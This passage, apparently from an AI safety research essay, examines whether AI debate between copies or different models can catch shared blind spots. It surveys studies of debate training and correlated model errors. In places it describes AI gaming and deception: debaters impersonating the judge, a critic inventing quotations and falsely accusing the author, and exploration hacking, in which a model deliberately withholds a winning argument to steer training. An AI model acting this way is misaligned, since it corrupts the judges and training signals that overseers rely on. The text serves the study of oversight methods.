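For the care-home plan, a comparable prompt would ask each copy to list what makes a care home good to live in before it assesses the plan. A model that has read research on residents' wishes would probably include having a say in one's day. The prompt could therefore help with blind spots where a model knows that people mind losing control but doesn't think of it while looking for objections. It would help less if the value error also affected the list, for example by filling it with hygiene, staffing and safe floors.

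Asking a copy to answer as a resident may work better, because the copy has to predict someone else's view of what matters instead of giving its own. But the result depends on who chooses the roles. A director might think of a resident and her daughter, while copies that choose their own roles might pick a nurse, an accountant and a fire inspector, and produce the familiar objections about falls, costs and locked doors.

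Researchers could test this directly with fairly modest resources. They could collect flaws that people have pointed out in real plans, ask a model for 300 unprompted assessments of each plan, and keep the flaws that no assessment mentions. If the assessments are independent samples, the researchers could be 95% confident that the model's true rate of raising such a flaw is below 1%. They could then count how often each flaw appears under general prompts and assigned roles that don't name it. If a prompt raised the rate to 10%, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of twenty reports included the flaw, and a director who read them all before any discussion would probably see it.

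## Setting copies against each other before a judge

A debater with an assigned side can't go along with the other copies as it could in a discussion. Suppose a developer assigns one copy to defend the care-home plan and another to oppose it. Both would have approved the plan if asked, but the opponent now has to find something wrong with it. Researchers have tested how well models argue against their own views, when a critic is useful to a judge, and what happens when one model trains for both sides of a debate. These experiments provide only indirect evidence, because nobody has directly measured how often an assigned opponent raises an objection that the same model never raises unprompted.

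### What an assigned side adds

A copy that assesses the plan can stop looking once it has found no serious problem, but a copy that has to oppose the plan must keep looking. If the opposing copy has room for six objections, the director will hear about the residents' choice if it is the fifth objection the copy thinks of, but not if it is the fiftieth.

When copies are assigned sides, the director also has to judge each objection by its content. A copy that chooses its own side objects only when it thinks it has found a problem, so the objection is itself a warning, but an assigned opponent objects to good and bad plans alike.

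In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) showed that training copies of a model to argue assigned sides can make a judge more accurate. Two copies of a small Llama 3 model debated questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't read the stories. One copy defended the correct answer and the other defended the wrong answer that human annotators found most tempting. The model wrote two versions of a speech, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers.

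Little of this benefit seems to have come from the debaters refuting each other. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time after hearing a single model argue for one answer, 75% after reading separate cases for both answers side by side, and 77% after a debate in which each side could respond to the other. Hearing a case for each answer helped most, and assigning each debater a side guarantees that the judge hears both.

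That is encouraging for the problem of shared blind spots, because an opponent may be able to build a good case without noticing the gap in its rival's speech. But these debaters could search a story for quotations, and the trained model quoted almost twice as much text as the untrained one. A copy opposing the care-home plan could likewise quote a resident's complaint if the file contained one, but with only rotas and figures on falls, it would have to think of the objection itself.

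### Arguing against one's own view

An opponent that does raise the residents' choice still has to argue for a value it doesn't share. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They collected 300 questions without an agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views. Each model answered every question five times, then answered reworded versions. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its view when the wording changed. One question was whether to forbid a roommate who hopes for a career in music from practising an instrument, and the models put the roommate's freedom first.

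Each pair of models then debated every question twice, swapping sides in between. Both debaters gave three speeches of up to about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner. Carro and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Overall, o3 came first with a rating of +110.7, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at +12.9, GPT-4o at −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88.3. Carro and colleagues then gave each model one rating for debates in which it defended its own view and another for debates in which it opposed that view. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own view. The same was true when a single model tried to persuade the judge without an opponent.

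If this carries over to copies, a shared value error puts the opponent at a disadvantage. The copy defending the care-home plan argues for what both copies believe, and its equally skilled rival has to argue against it. As an illustration, an advantage of 100 Elo points would mean the defender wins 64% of the time. The measured gap varied between models and debate formats, and none of the debates were between copies of the same model.

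The reason for the gap is uncertain too. A difference in skill can't explain it, because the models swapped sides, but the side a model believes in may be easier to defend. The judge picked the same answer to a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whoever was arguing for it, and Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. If the judge and the debaters tended to share a view, a model arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for the judge's. In that case, an opponent of the care-home plan would be at the greatest disadvantage before a model judge with the same value error. It might have the easier side before a director who cares about residents' choice, provided it raised the subject.

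Another test supports the argument that a debater only needs to predict what the judge will object to. In some debates, the models chose a side after reading a description of a judge likely to disagree with them, such as a vindictive person inclined to vigilante justice. They often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed to favour, which they rarely did without a description. The models were willing to argue for something they didn't believe, but they had learned what the judge cared about from the description, whereas two copies debating the care-home plan would have to work that out for themselves.

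Carro and colleagues found a contrary result when they had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it. GPT-5-chat more often judged the argument against the model's own view clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Models also tended to give more examples when arguing against what they believed. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human liars, who have to work harder and produce more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far the comparison holds for AI systems.

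So an assigned opponent probably won't argue weakly just because it agrees with the other side. It may even look harder for material. But an argument can be clear, relevant and well supported without containing the decisive point, and a detailed attack on the rota would score well on all three.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. A developer who expects the opponent to be at a disadvantage could let it speak second, although this would help its bad objections as much as its good ones.

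### A critic that shares the author's blind spot

Carro and colleagues couldn't tell whether their judge chose correctly, because the questions had no agreed answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses tasks that a program can mark: 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. As described earlier, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said.

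The table gives the gain over consultancy, which has no critic. The score, macro-F1, weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the solution for itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
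|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3 points, because it raised the judge's score without a critic. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, which is also what the director needs. But in those three pairings, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. The judges had largely acquired the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and probably some of its blind spots too.

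A developer who compares the critic and the judge on average performance could easily miss this. Suppose one in twenty flawed care-home plans takes away the residents' choice and the rest have ordinary flaws. The critic detects 90% of the ordinary flaws but never detects the loss of choice, because both copies share a value error on that question. The director, working alone, detects 60% of the ordinary flaws and 40% of the cases of lost choice. Overall, the critic catches 85.5% of the flawed plans and the director 59%, so the critic appears very helpful. But if the director relies on the critic's verdict, detection of lost choice drops from 40% to zero.

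The director could avoid this by continuing to check everything independently, but that is harder when the critic finds no problem with the plan, because the director then has nothing specific to look up. If the critic instead claimed that nobody covers the early shift, the director could check the rota.

The critics in these experiments erred mostly by approving wrong solutions and seldom by inventing faults in correct ones. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would problems that are hard to check, and the results don't distinguish between the two. A pilot study on mathematics gives an example of what a shared misreading can look like. The proposer misunderstood one of the conditions in a problem about handing out sweets to 25 students and answered 300, which differed from the official answer. The critic, running on the same model, confirmed the arithmetic and called the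 derivation sound without questioning how the proposer had read the problem.

The experimenters also used the same 122-billion-parameter Qwen model as proposer, critic and judge. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points with the original prompt. With the simpler prompt it fell from 7.3 to 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from the stronger judge doing better by itself. This suggests that a copy has little to add when the judge is already as capable as the critic, but it isn't evidence that the copies shared specific errors.

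Longer debates made no difference. Where debate helped, the critic's first statement produced the whole gain, and judges reached the same verdict with or without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. More rounds of argument are therefore unlikely to make up for an objection missing from the opening. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* presents its explanation as a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings, and makes no claim about tasks that a program can't mark.

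### Training one model for both sides

These critics were free to agree and had no training in debate. A reward for winning might teach a critic to look further. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both author and critic. The author solved a competition-style maths problem, and the critic attacked the solution, usually in no more than 100 words. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If three quarters of the votes favoured the author, the author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training in both roles updated the same weights, while the judge stayed fixed.

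Kenton and colleagues wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task. Reward hacking was severe when the author model trained without a critic. The judge gave rising rewards while the answers got worse. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

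With a critic, the author didn't develop these tricks, and the judge's accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer than it did without one. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the author trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because without an answer key a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

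Sharing weights evidently doesn't make a critic useless. But the critic and author had to improve together. In preliminary trials, critics that didn't learn gave no better results than training without a critic. The reward also changed the critic's behaviour far more than its instructions did. Whether the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against the author, the critic often conceded early in training and almost never did later.

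The trained critic mainly pointed out steps that the author had really skipped and quibbled over the wording of problems, for example by asking whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by cutting back its reasoning, the critic also invented quotations and falsely accused the author of misreading the problem. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end with the players exploiting the judge like this unless the developer restricts them. A critic trained this way would probably never tell the director that the care-home plan is fine, but it might argue over the definition of an early shift before it mentioned the residents.

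Accuracy stopped improving after about 40% of the training. To see whether the two roles were still learning, the researchers let each play against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the author for about 40%. They don't know why progress stopped, but part of the problem may have been the difficulty of persuading the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when they used the answer key to reward it for doing so, but it learned slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

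Part of the problem may lie in the judge's own errors. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained much smaller models without a critic and found that weaker judges ended up accepting more wrong answers. He couldn't determine whether this depended on the judge's ability alone or on its ability relative to the model being trained. If the cause is the judge's own errors, a judge that undervalues choice would provide poor training even for a debater no more capable than itself.

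Kenton and colleagues warn that results may differ on tasks involving value judgements. Without an objective answer, a model judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive or flattering. An answer key also let the researchers detect the reward hacking and test what the critic could learn. The care-home plan has no answer key, so if the debaters and the judge all undervalued choice, their rewards could remain steady throughout training and nothing would look wrong.

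### An objection that no copy tries

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's sketch of one for a debate-trained system, by Buhl and colleagues, depends on four claims. The first is that the debaters have learned to play close to the best possible strategy. The second is that debaters that play this well make few mistakes. The third is that the error rate stays low once the system is in use, and the fourth is that the remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

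The claim about near-best play requires what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. The main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a winning argument so that training won't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to obtain such guarantees. They add that training might also get stuck without any deceit, at a point where no small change in strategy improves the reward but a very different strategy would. They have no good evidence against this second possibility, which is the one that a shared blind spot makes more likely.

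A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the opponent of the care-home plan can either raise the residents' choice, which it does with probability p, or dispute the rota. In the earlier example, the expected reward was +0.8 for raising choice and −0.4 for disputing the rota, a difference of Δ = 1.2. A basic form of reinforcement learning adjusts the model's preference for an option in proportion to the effect on expected reward. The probability p then grows at the rate

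ηΔp²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of learning. Because p is squared, a rare objection spreads very slowly even if it nearly always wins. An opponent that starts out raising choice in one debate out of 10,000 needs about 93 times as much training to reach one debate in two as an opponent that starts at one in 100. If p is zero, it stays at zero. Other training methods can learn faster from rare successes, but they all depend on the model producing the objection at least once.

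In the training set-up used by Arnesen and colleagues, each round added 7,512 pairs of speeches, and the model learned from the difference within each pair. If one speech in a thousand contained a certain winning objection, about 15 pairs would include it. If only one in 100,000 did, there would be an 86% chance that no pair included it, in which case the model would learn nothing about how well the objection works.

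The defender of the plan would learn nothing about the objection either. Both copies' results would level off, just as they would if the copies had run out of ways to improve. Matches between earlier and later versions, like those Kenton and colleagues ran, wouldn't reveal the difference if every version overlooked the same objection.

UK AISI lists several possible ways to check whether training has explored enough. One is to keep training the opponent while holding the defender fixed. If the defender's reward doesn't fall, that is evidence that it had no hidden weakness. But an opponent that never raises the residents' choice would also fail to reduce the defender's reward, so the test would be falsely reassuring. A second check is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see whether the best of them would have earned much more reward. A set of 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of including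 an objection that the trusted model raises once in a thousand attempts. But if the trusted model is an earlier version of the debater, it may have the same blind spot and never raise the objection.

Methods that examine a model's internals might do better where the model knows that people mind losing control of their day but doesn't think of it during a debate. The knowledge is there to be found, as it is when a model deliberately withholds an argument. Buhl and colleagues expect that exploration guarantees will need new methods of this kind.

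Even a system that met the sketch's limit on errors could have a blind spot. If the limit were 1%, and 0.5% of all questions concerned plans that take away people's choice, the system could get every one of those wrong and still pass. Buhl and colleagues allow that the remaining errors could be the worst possible, so they restrict the system to settings where a few bad answers do little harm. They also propose debating each finished research paper several times and using it only if it passes every time, but a flaw that no copy raises would get through all the debates.

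Setting copies against each other can therefore expose a flaw that neither would volunteer, as long as the opponent occasionally raises it and the judge responds when it does. A developer can make this more likely by varying the opponent's prompts during training. If prompting the opponent to answer as a resident made it mention choice in one debate in 100 instead of one in 10,000, rewards could reinforce the habit, which might persist after the developer removed the prompt. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards could override a debater's instructions. This is somewhat encouraging, but it isn't evidence that a habit learned under one prompt would carry over to others.

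## Debaters built from different models

If every copy of a model overlooks the residents' choice, a developer could have another company's model argue against the care-home plan. The other model has different weights and probably learned from somewhat different data, so it may notice what the copies miss. How much this helps depends on how different the two models are. Researchers have studied this difference mainly by comparing the mistakes models make on questions with known answers. They have also tested teams of different models, but mostly in cooperative discussions rather than debates before a judge.

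### How alike the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. When two real models both answered incorrectly, they matched 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Some of this matching probably comes from the questions rather than the models, because question writers include wrong answers that tempt almost anyone. But that can't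 explain why a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that two models will make different mistakes.

More accurate models were also more likely to make the same mistakes. Based on Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models from different companies would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong, if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. If each was one standard deviation less accurate, they would do so 52% of the time. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. The pattern was weaker on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared company added about seven points and a shared architecture about eight, more than accuracy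 did.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure they call CAPA. It starts from the observed agreement, which is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer according to the probabilities it gives the options. It then subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. If the models put average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the correct answer, and every question has m options, the expected agreement is

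a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1).

CAPA is then

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

CAPA is 0 for independent models and higher for models whose mistakes overlap. For example, suppose two models that are always certain each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. They miss ten of the same questions and give the same wrong answer to eight of those. Both are right on 70 questions, so they agree on 78. Independent models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65.3%, so CAPA is (0.78 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.37. By Kim and colleagues' measure, the models match on 80% of their shared errors. If they missed only five of the same questions and matched on four, that figure would still be 80%, but CAPA would fall to 0.11. CAPA is more useful for finding blind spots because it also reflects how often both models miss the same question.

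Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and an unusual architecture didn't seem to prevent it.

Both studies used models that are now old, but newer results are similar. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 leading models tested were wrong on 16 of 480 questions (3.3%), and on 6 of 200 questions in a harder set. They all failed on the same question far more often than the average correlation between pairs of models would suggest, and the gap remained with only one model per company. With so few questions, the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%. Still, the pattern matches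 the thousand care-home plans, where the average correlation revealed little about the flaws that everyone missed.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, gives more hopeful results. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A judge who could recognise a correct minority answer would do much better than the vote, which is a good argument for having different models debate instead of vote.

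### Two kinds of judge, wrong in the same places

Assessing a care-home plan is more like marking an essay than taking an exam, because people decide what counts as good. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether models of very different designs make different mistakes on this kind of task. They compared three ordinary language models, one each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All five judged material that people had already rated, including essays by language learners and chatbot replies.

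From each of seven sets of graded judgements, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors Jev had made most confidently. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict on 96% of these 84 items, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. They repeated the Decider's most confident errors 86.5% of the time, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies gave almost the same results.

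An error here means a verdict that differs from the raters' average. On the sets with several raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The models' verdicts may therefore have matched those of some raters, which isn't clearly a mistake. But they tended to match the same raters, which matters to a director who wants to hear every reasonable view of the plan.

Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't determine the cause. One possibility is shared training. The Decider is a modified Alibaba model, and some of its training examples carry labels from an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three language models. Another possibility is that the rating instructions left out conventions the human raters knew.

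Kim and colleagues found a comparable overlap in ratings of job applicants. They simulated firms that each interview the quarter of applicants their model ranks highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview when each firm used a randomly picked language model, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were probably weak by any standard, but the result shows that using a variety of models may do little to protect someone they all rate too low.

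### What mixed teams achieved

Mixing models looked very promising in an early experiment. In *RECONCILE*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 discuss questions for up to three rounds. Each model gave an answer, an explanation and a level of confidence, then read the others' explanations grouped by answer. The models also saw examples of human explanations that had led another model to correct itself. A confidence-weighted vote decided the final answer. On common-sense questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, the mixed team was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.2% for three copies of ChatGPT following the same procedure.

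Part of this difference may come from better members, since Claude 2 alone scored 74% and ChatGPT alone 67%. But the team did better than any of its members. A vote on their first answers scored 74.3%, and two rounds of discussion raised this to 79.0%, so the discussion evidently helped. GPT-4, a much stronger model, also seemed to benefit from a mixed team. A team of GPT-4 and two weaker models scored 87.7%, compared with 83.7% for three copies of GPT-4 in an ordinary discussion. These results come from samples of 100 questions.

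Later work found that weaker members can also make stronger ones less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, listed from strongest to weakest. The table gives the majority vote's accuracy, in per cent, before and after two rounds of discussion.

| Team | Common sense | General knowledge | School maths |
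|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

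Three copies of Llama scored three to five points lower after debating, and replacing one of them with Mistral roughly doubled the loss. Two Llamas improved on general knowledge and maths after debating with GPT-4o-mini, but not on common sense. Whether mixing models helped or hurt therefore depended on the combination of models and the subject. Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that mixing helped some small teams and hurt others.

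Wynn and colleagues found that models switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model was most likely to give up a right answer when no other member shared it, and promising the models a reward for correct answers didn't help. This is a serious problem for catching blind spots, because if only one member thinks of the residents' choice, that member starts the discussion in the position where models most often give way. A debater with an assigned side has more reason to persist, because it loses if it concedes.

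In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of five discussion methods, using copies of one model at a time. They tested four models on nine sets of questions. No method beat a single model told to think step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and question set. They then had each participant draw its model at random from a varied group, and report that this improved every method. This suggests that using copies accounts for part of the methods' poor performance. But the improved discussions may still be no better than the strongest member working alone, and questions with known answers can't show whether a mixed team raises more considerations.

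### Committees on opinion questions

The closest evidence on values comes from questions that have no right answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) took 50 such questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions asked in many countries, including whether people agree that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Qian compared three kinds of committee: copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three related models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol), and models from three companies (GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling).

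Every member first chose an answer privately and wrote a paragraph defending it. The members then replied to one another for four or five turns. On each turn, a member wrote a reply, stated how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and gave its current answer to the survey question. The others saw only the reply. Qian varied the instructions from turn to turn, telling a member to look for common ground (friendly), telling it to test each position and not to agree without a good reason (hostile), or adding nothing (neutral).

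The table covers debates between two members. The second and third columns give the share of replies that leaned towards disagreement, and the last column compares each member's first answer with its last.

| Committee | Disagreed, neutral instructions | Disagreed, hostile instructions | Changed answer in a turn | Ended with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 12.3% | 12.0% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
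| Related models | 23.7% | 23.0% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Models from three companies | 21.0% | 43.7% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Hostile instructions made copies qualify their agreement but didn't make them disagree more often. In mixed committees, the same instructions doubled the share of disagreeing replies. A model from another company read the replies without seeing the instructions or the members' own ratings. It mostly confirmed those ratings, so the extra disagreement was present in the text. Only nine of the 7,797 replies disagreed strongly.

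But members of mixed committees changed their answers no more than copies of one model did. Across all committees of two or three, members kept their first answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answer most often, but only in 12.4% of comparisons, when debating related models.

To test whether stronger opposition would make a difference, Qian privately instructed one member of a mixed pair to argue against its partner's main conclusion in 300 cases. The partners disagreed in 76% of their replies, up from about 26% without the instruction, but they changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4%. For two of the models, Qian could also read the probabilities behind their answers. On a seven-point scale, Qwen rated its own earlier reasoning 5.5 after forced opposition, compared with 6.8 after filler text of similar length. Inkling's rating hardly changed,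 and both models remained nearly certain of their answers.

When a member strongly agreed with its partner's objection, it changed its answer in all 16 sampled cases among copies and in 11 of 20 among mixed pairs. One member changed its answer after its partner explained how people would ordinarily read the survey question, which the member hadn't considered. Qian suspects that such gaps are rare when all members work from the same prompt and similar knowledge. He recommends giving members different information or tools instead of relying on differences between models, but leaves testing this to future work.

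### What an outside judge could still learn

Unchanged answers would be disappointing if the members had to decide the question together, but debaters before a judge don't need to change their minds. Each debater gains by defending its side to the end, so even an excellent debate could look like one of Qian's mixed committees, with plenty of disagreement and no changed answers.

Qian's example of the university question shows that a count of changed answers can miss substantial changes in reasoning. Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys, but Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted the corrections and rewrote its paragraph, but kept the same answer. A person reading the exchange would have learned that two common arguments for equal education are weaker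 than they look.

Disagreement doesn't prove that a reader learned something, either. Two models could argue about the definition of a fundamental right for four turns without mentioning anything new. To measure learning, researchers would have to ask readers for their answers before and after they read the exchange. The result may depend on who reads it, since *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate helped human judges but not weaker AI judges.

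A simpler test would compare the paragraphs that debaters write before any contact with each other. If three models from different companies mention considerations that no copy of Terra mentions in, say, a hundred attempts, mixing models has widened the range a judge could hear. Otherwise, more disagreement in the later turns probably won't help much.

### What a different debater has to supply

To restore debate's soundness guarantee where copies fail, a different debater must be able to see the flaw that the copies miss. It must gain by pointing the flaw out, and it must be able enough for the judge to take the point seriously. Let s be the chance that it sees such a flaw, r the chance that it raises a flaw it has seen, and h the chance that the judge accepts a flaw it has raised. The share of the copies' blind spot that remains is then

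1 − s × r × h.

If the three chances are given invented values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their product is 0.21, so the different debater removes 21% of the blind spot. If copies miss 5% of all flaws, the mixed debate still misses about 4%. The earlier figure of 2.5% assumed that the director hears and accepts every flaw that any checker sees. If any of the three chances is zero, the different debater removes none of the blind spot.

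Shared training data mainly reduces s, the chance that a different model sees a flaw the copies have missed. This chance can be much lower than the model's overall detection rate. A model might catch 85% of all flaws but only 10% of those the copies missed. This corresponds to a positive covariance between the two models in the formula for joint misses. A developer should therefore choose an opponent by testing it on flaws the copies are known to miss, rather than by its leaderboard score. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the highest-scoring candidates may be among the least useful for this purpose.

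Similar preference training can produce the same gap even when the underlying text differs. If companies ask similar raters to reward similar answers, their models may learn to give weight to the same things. The stronger overlap that Goel and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models is consistent with this but doesn't prove the cause. The audit of personal advice described at the start is a more direct warning, because models from three companies leaned the same way on autonomy and family obligation. If two copies of one of those models forget the daughter who visits her father every day, bringing in a model from one of the other two companies might not help.

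If a model stands in for the human judge, preference training can also reduce a debater's reward for raising an objection. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a small Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues saw the same effect, which arises because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. A model judge that resembles the defender of the care-home plan might therefore mark down the one debater that sees the plan differently, and training would then teach that debater to drop the objection.

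If a director is the judge, a debater built from a different model could be a more effective opponent than a copy. Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, so an opponent that really gives weight to residents' choice would probably argue for it better than a copy that opposes the plan only because a developer told it to.

### When the different model is weaker

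Unlike copies of one model, which are always equally able, different models usually differ in ability. In Carro and colleagues' tournament, the highest and lowest ratings were 199 Elo points apart, so the weakest debater should beat the strongest only about 24% of the time. The weaker debater might well mention that residents will lose control over their day, but then have no good answer when the stronger one says that people soon get used to a routine.

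How much this matters depends on what the judge needs from the opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends checking in advance whether a critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer who followed this advice would reject a weaker model whose only strength is thinking of something the copies and the director don't, even though that strength could matter most for the care-home plan.

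A weaker model is more useful as an additional opponent than as a replacement. The earlier example of the thousand plans illustrates this, assuming that the director accepts every objection. The different checker misses 60% of the ordinary flaws and half of the hidden ones.

| Opponents whose objections the director reads | Flaws missed |
|---|---|
| One copy | 14.5% |
| The different model alone | 59.5% |
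| Two copies | 6.0% |
| One copy and the different model | 8.2% |
| Three copies | 5.1% |
| Two copies and the different model | 3.1% |

If only one copy is checking the plan, replacing it with the different model would make the checking much worse, and adding a second copy would catch more flaws than adding the different model. Once two copies are checking, the different model is the better addition. But a developer choosing two opponents might still make a mistake by looking only at the total number of flaws caught, because the flaws that two copies miss are almost all of one kind, and they will miss that kind again in the next plan.

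Unequal ability also complicates training, because training would reinforce any bad argument that the weaker model fails to refute. The developer could train the weaker model until it catches up, but that would lose some of the savings of using one model. It might also make the two models more alike. If both learn from the same judge's verdicts, both may come to raise whichever objections have worked on that judge before. No experiment described here has followed two different models through debate training, so it is unknown how long their differences would last.

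### Why the blind spot shrinks but may not disappear

If the director reads every member's objections separately, adding a different model can't enlarge a group's blind spot and will often shrink it. The 15 leading models all missed the same question only about 3% of the time, far less often than a typical single model would miss one. For many uses, that improvement may justify the cost.

But the soundness guarantee covers every false answer, including one whose flaw no current model would think of. The rules of a mixed debate don't ensure that any debater will name the decisive flaw. Adding models helps less and less if the remaining flaws are ones that shared data and training lead every model to overlook. Testing can't rule out such flaws, because people can only test for the kinds that somebody has noticed.

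## People as a source of the objections that models miss

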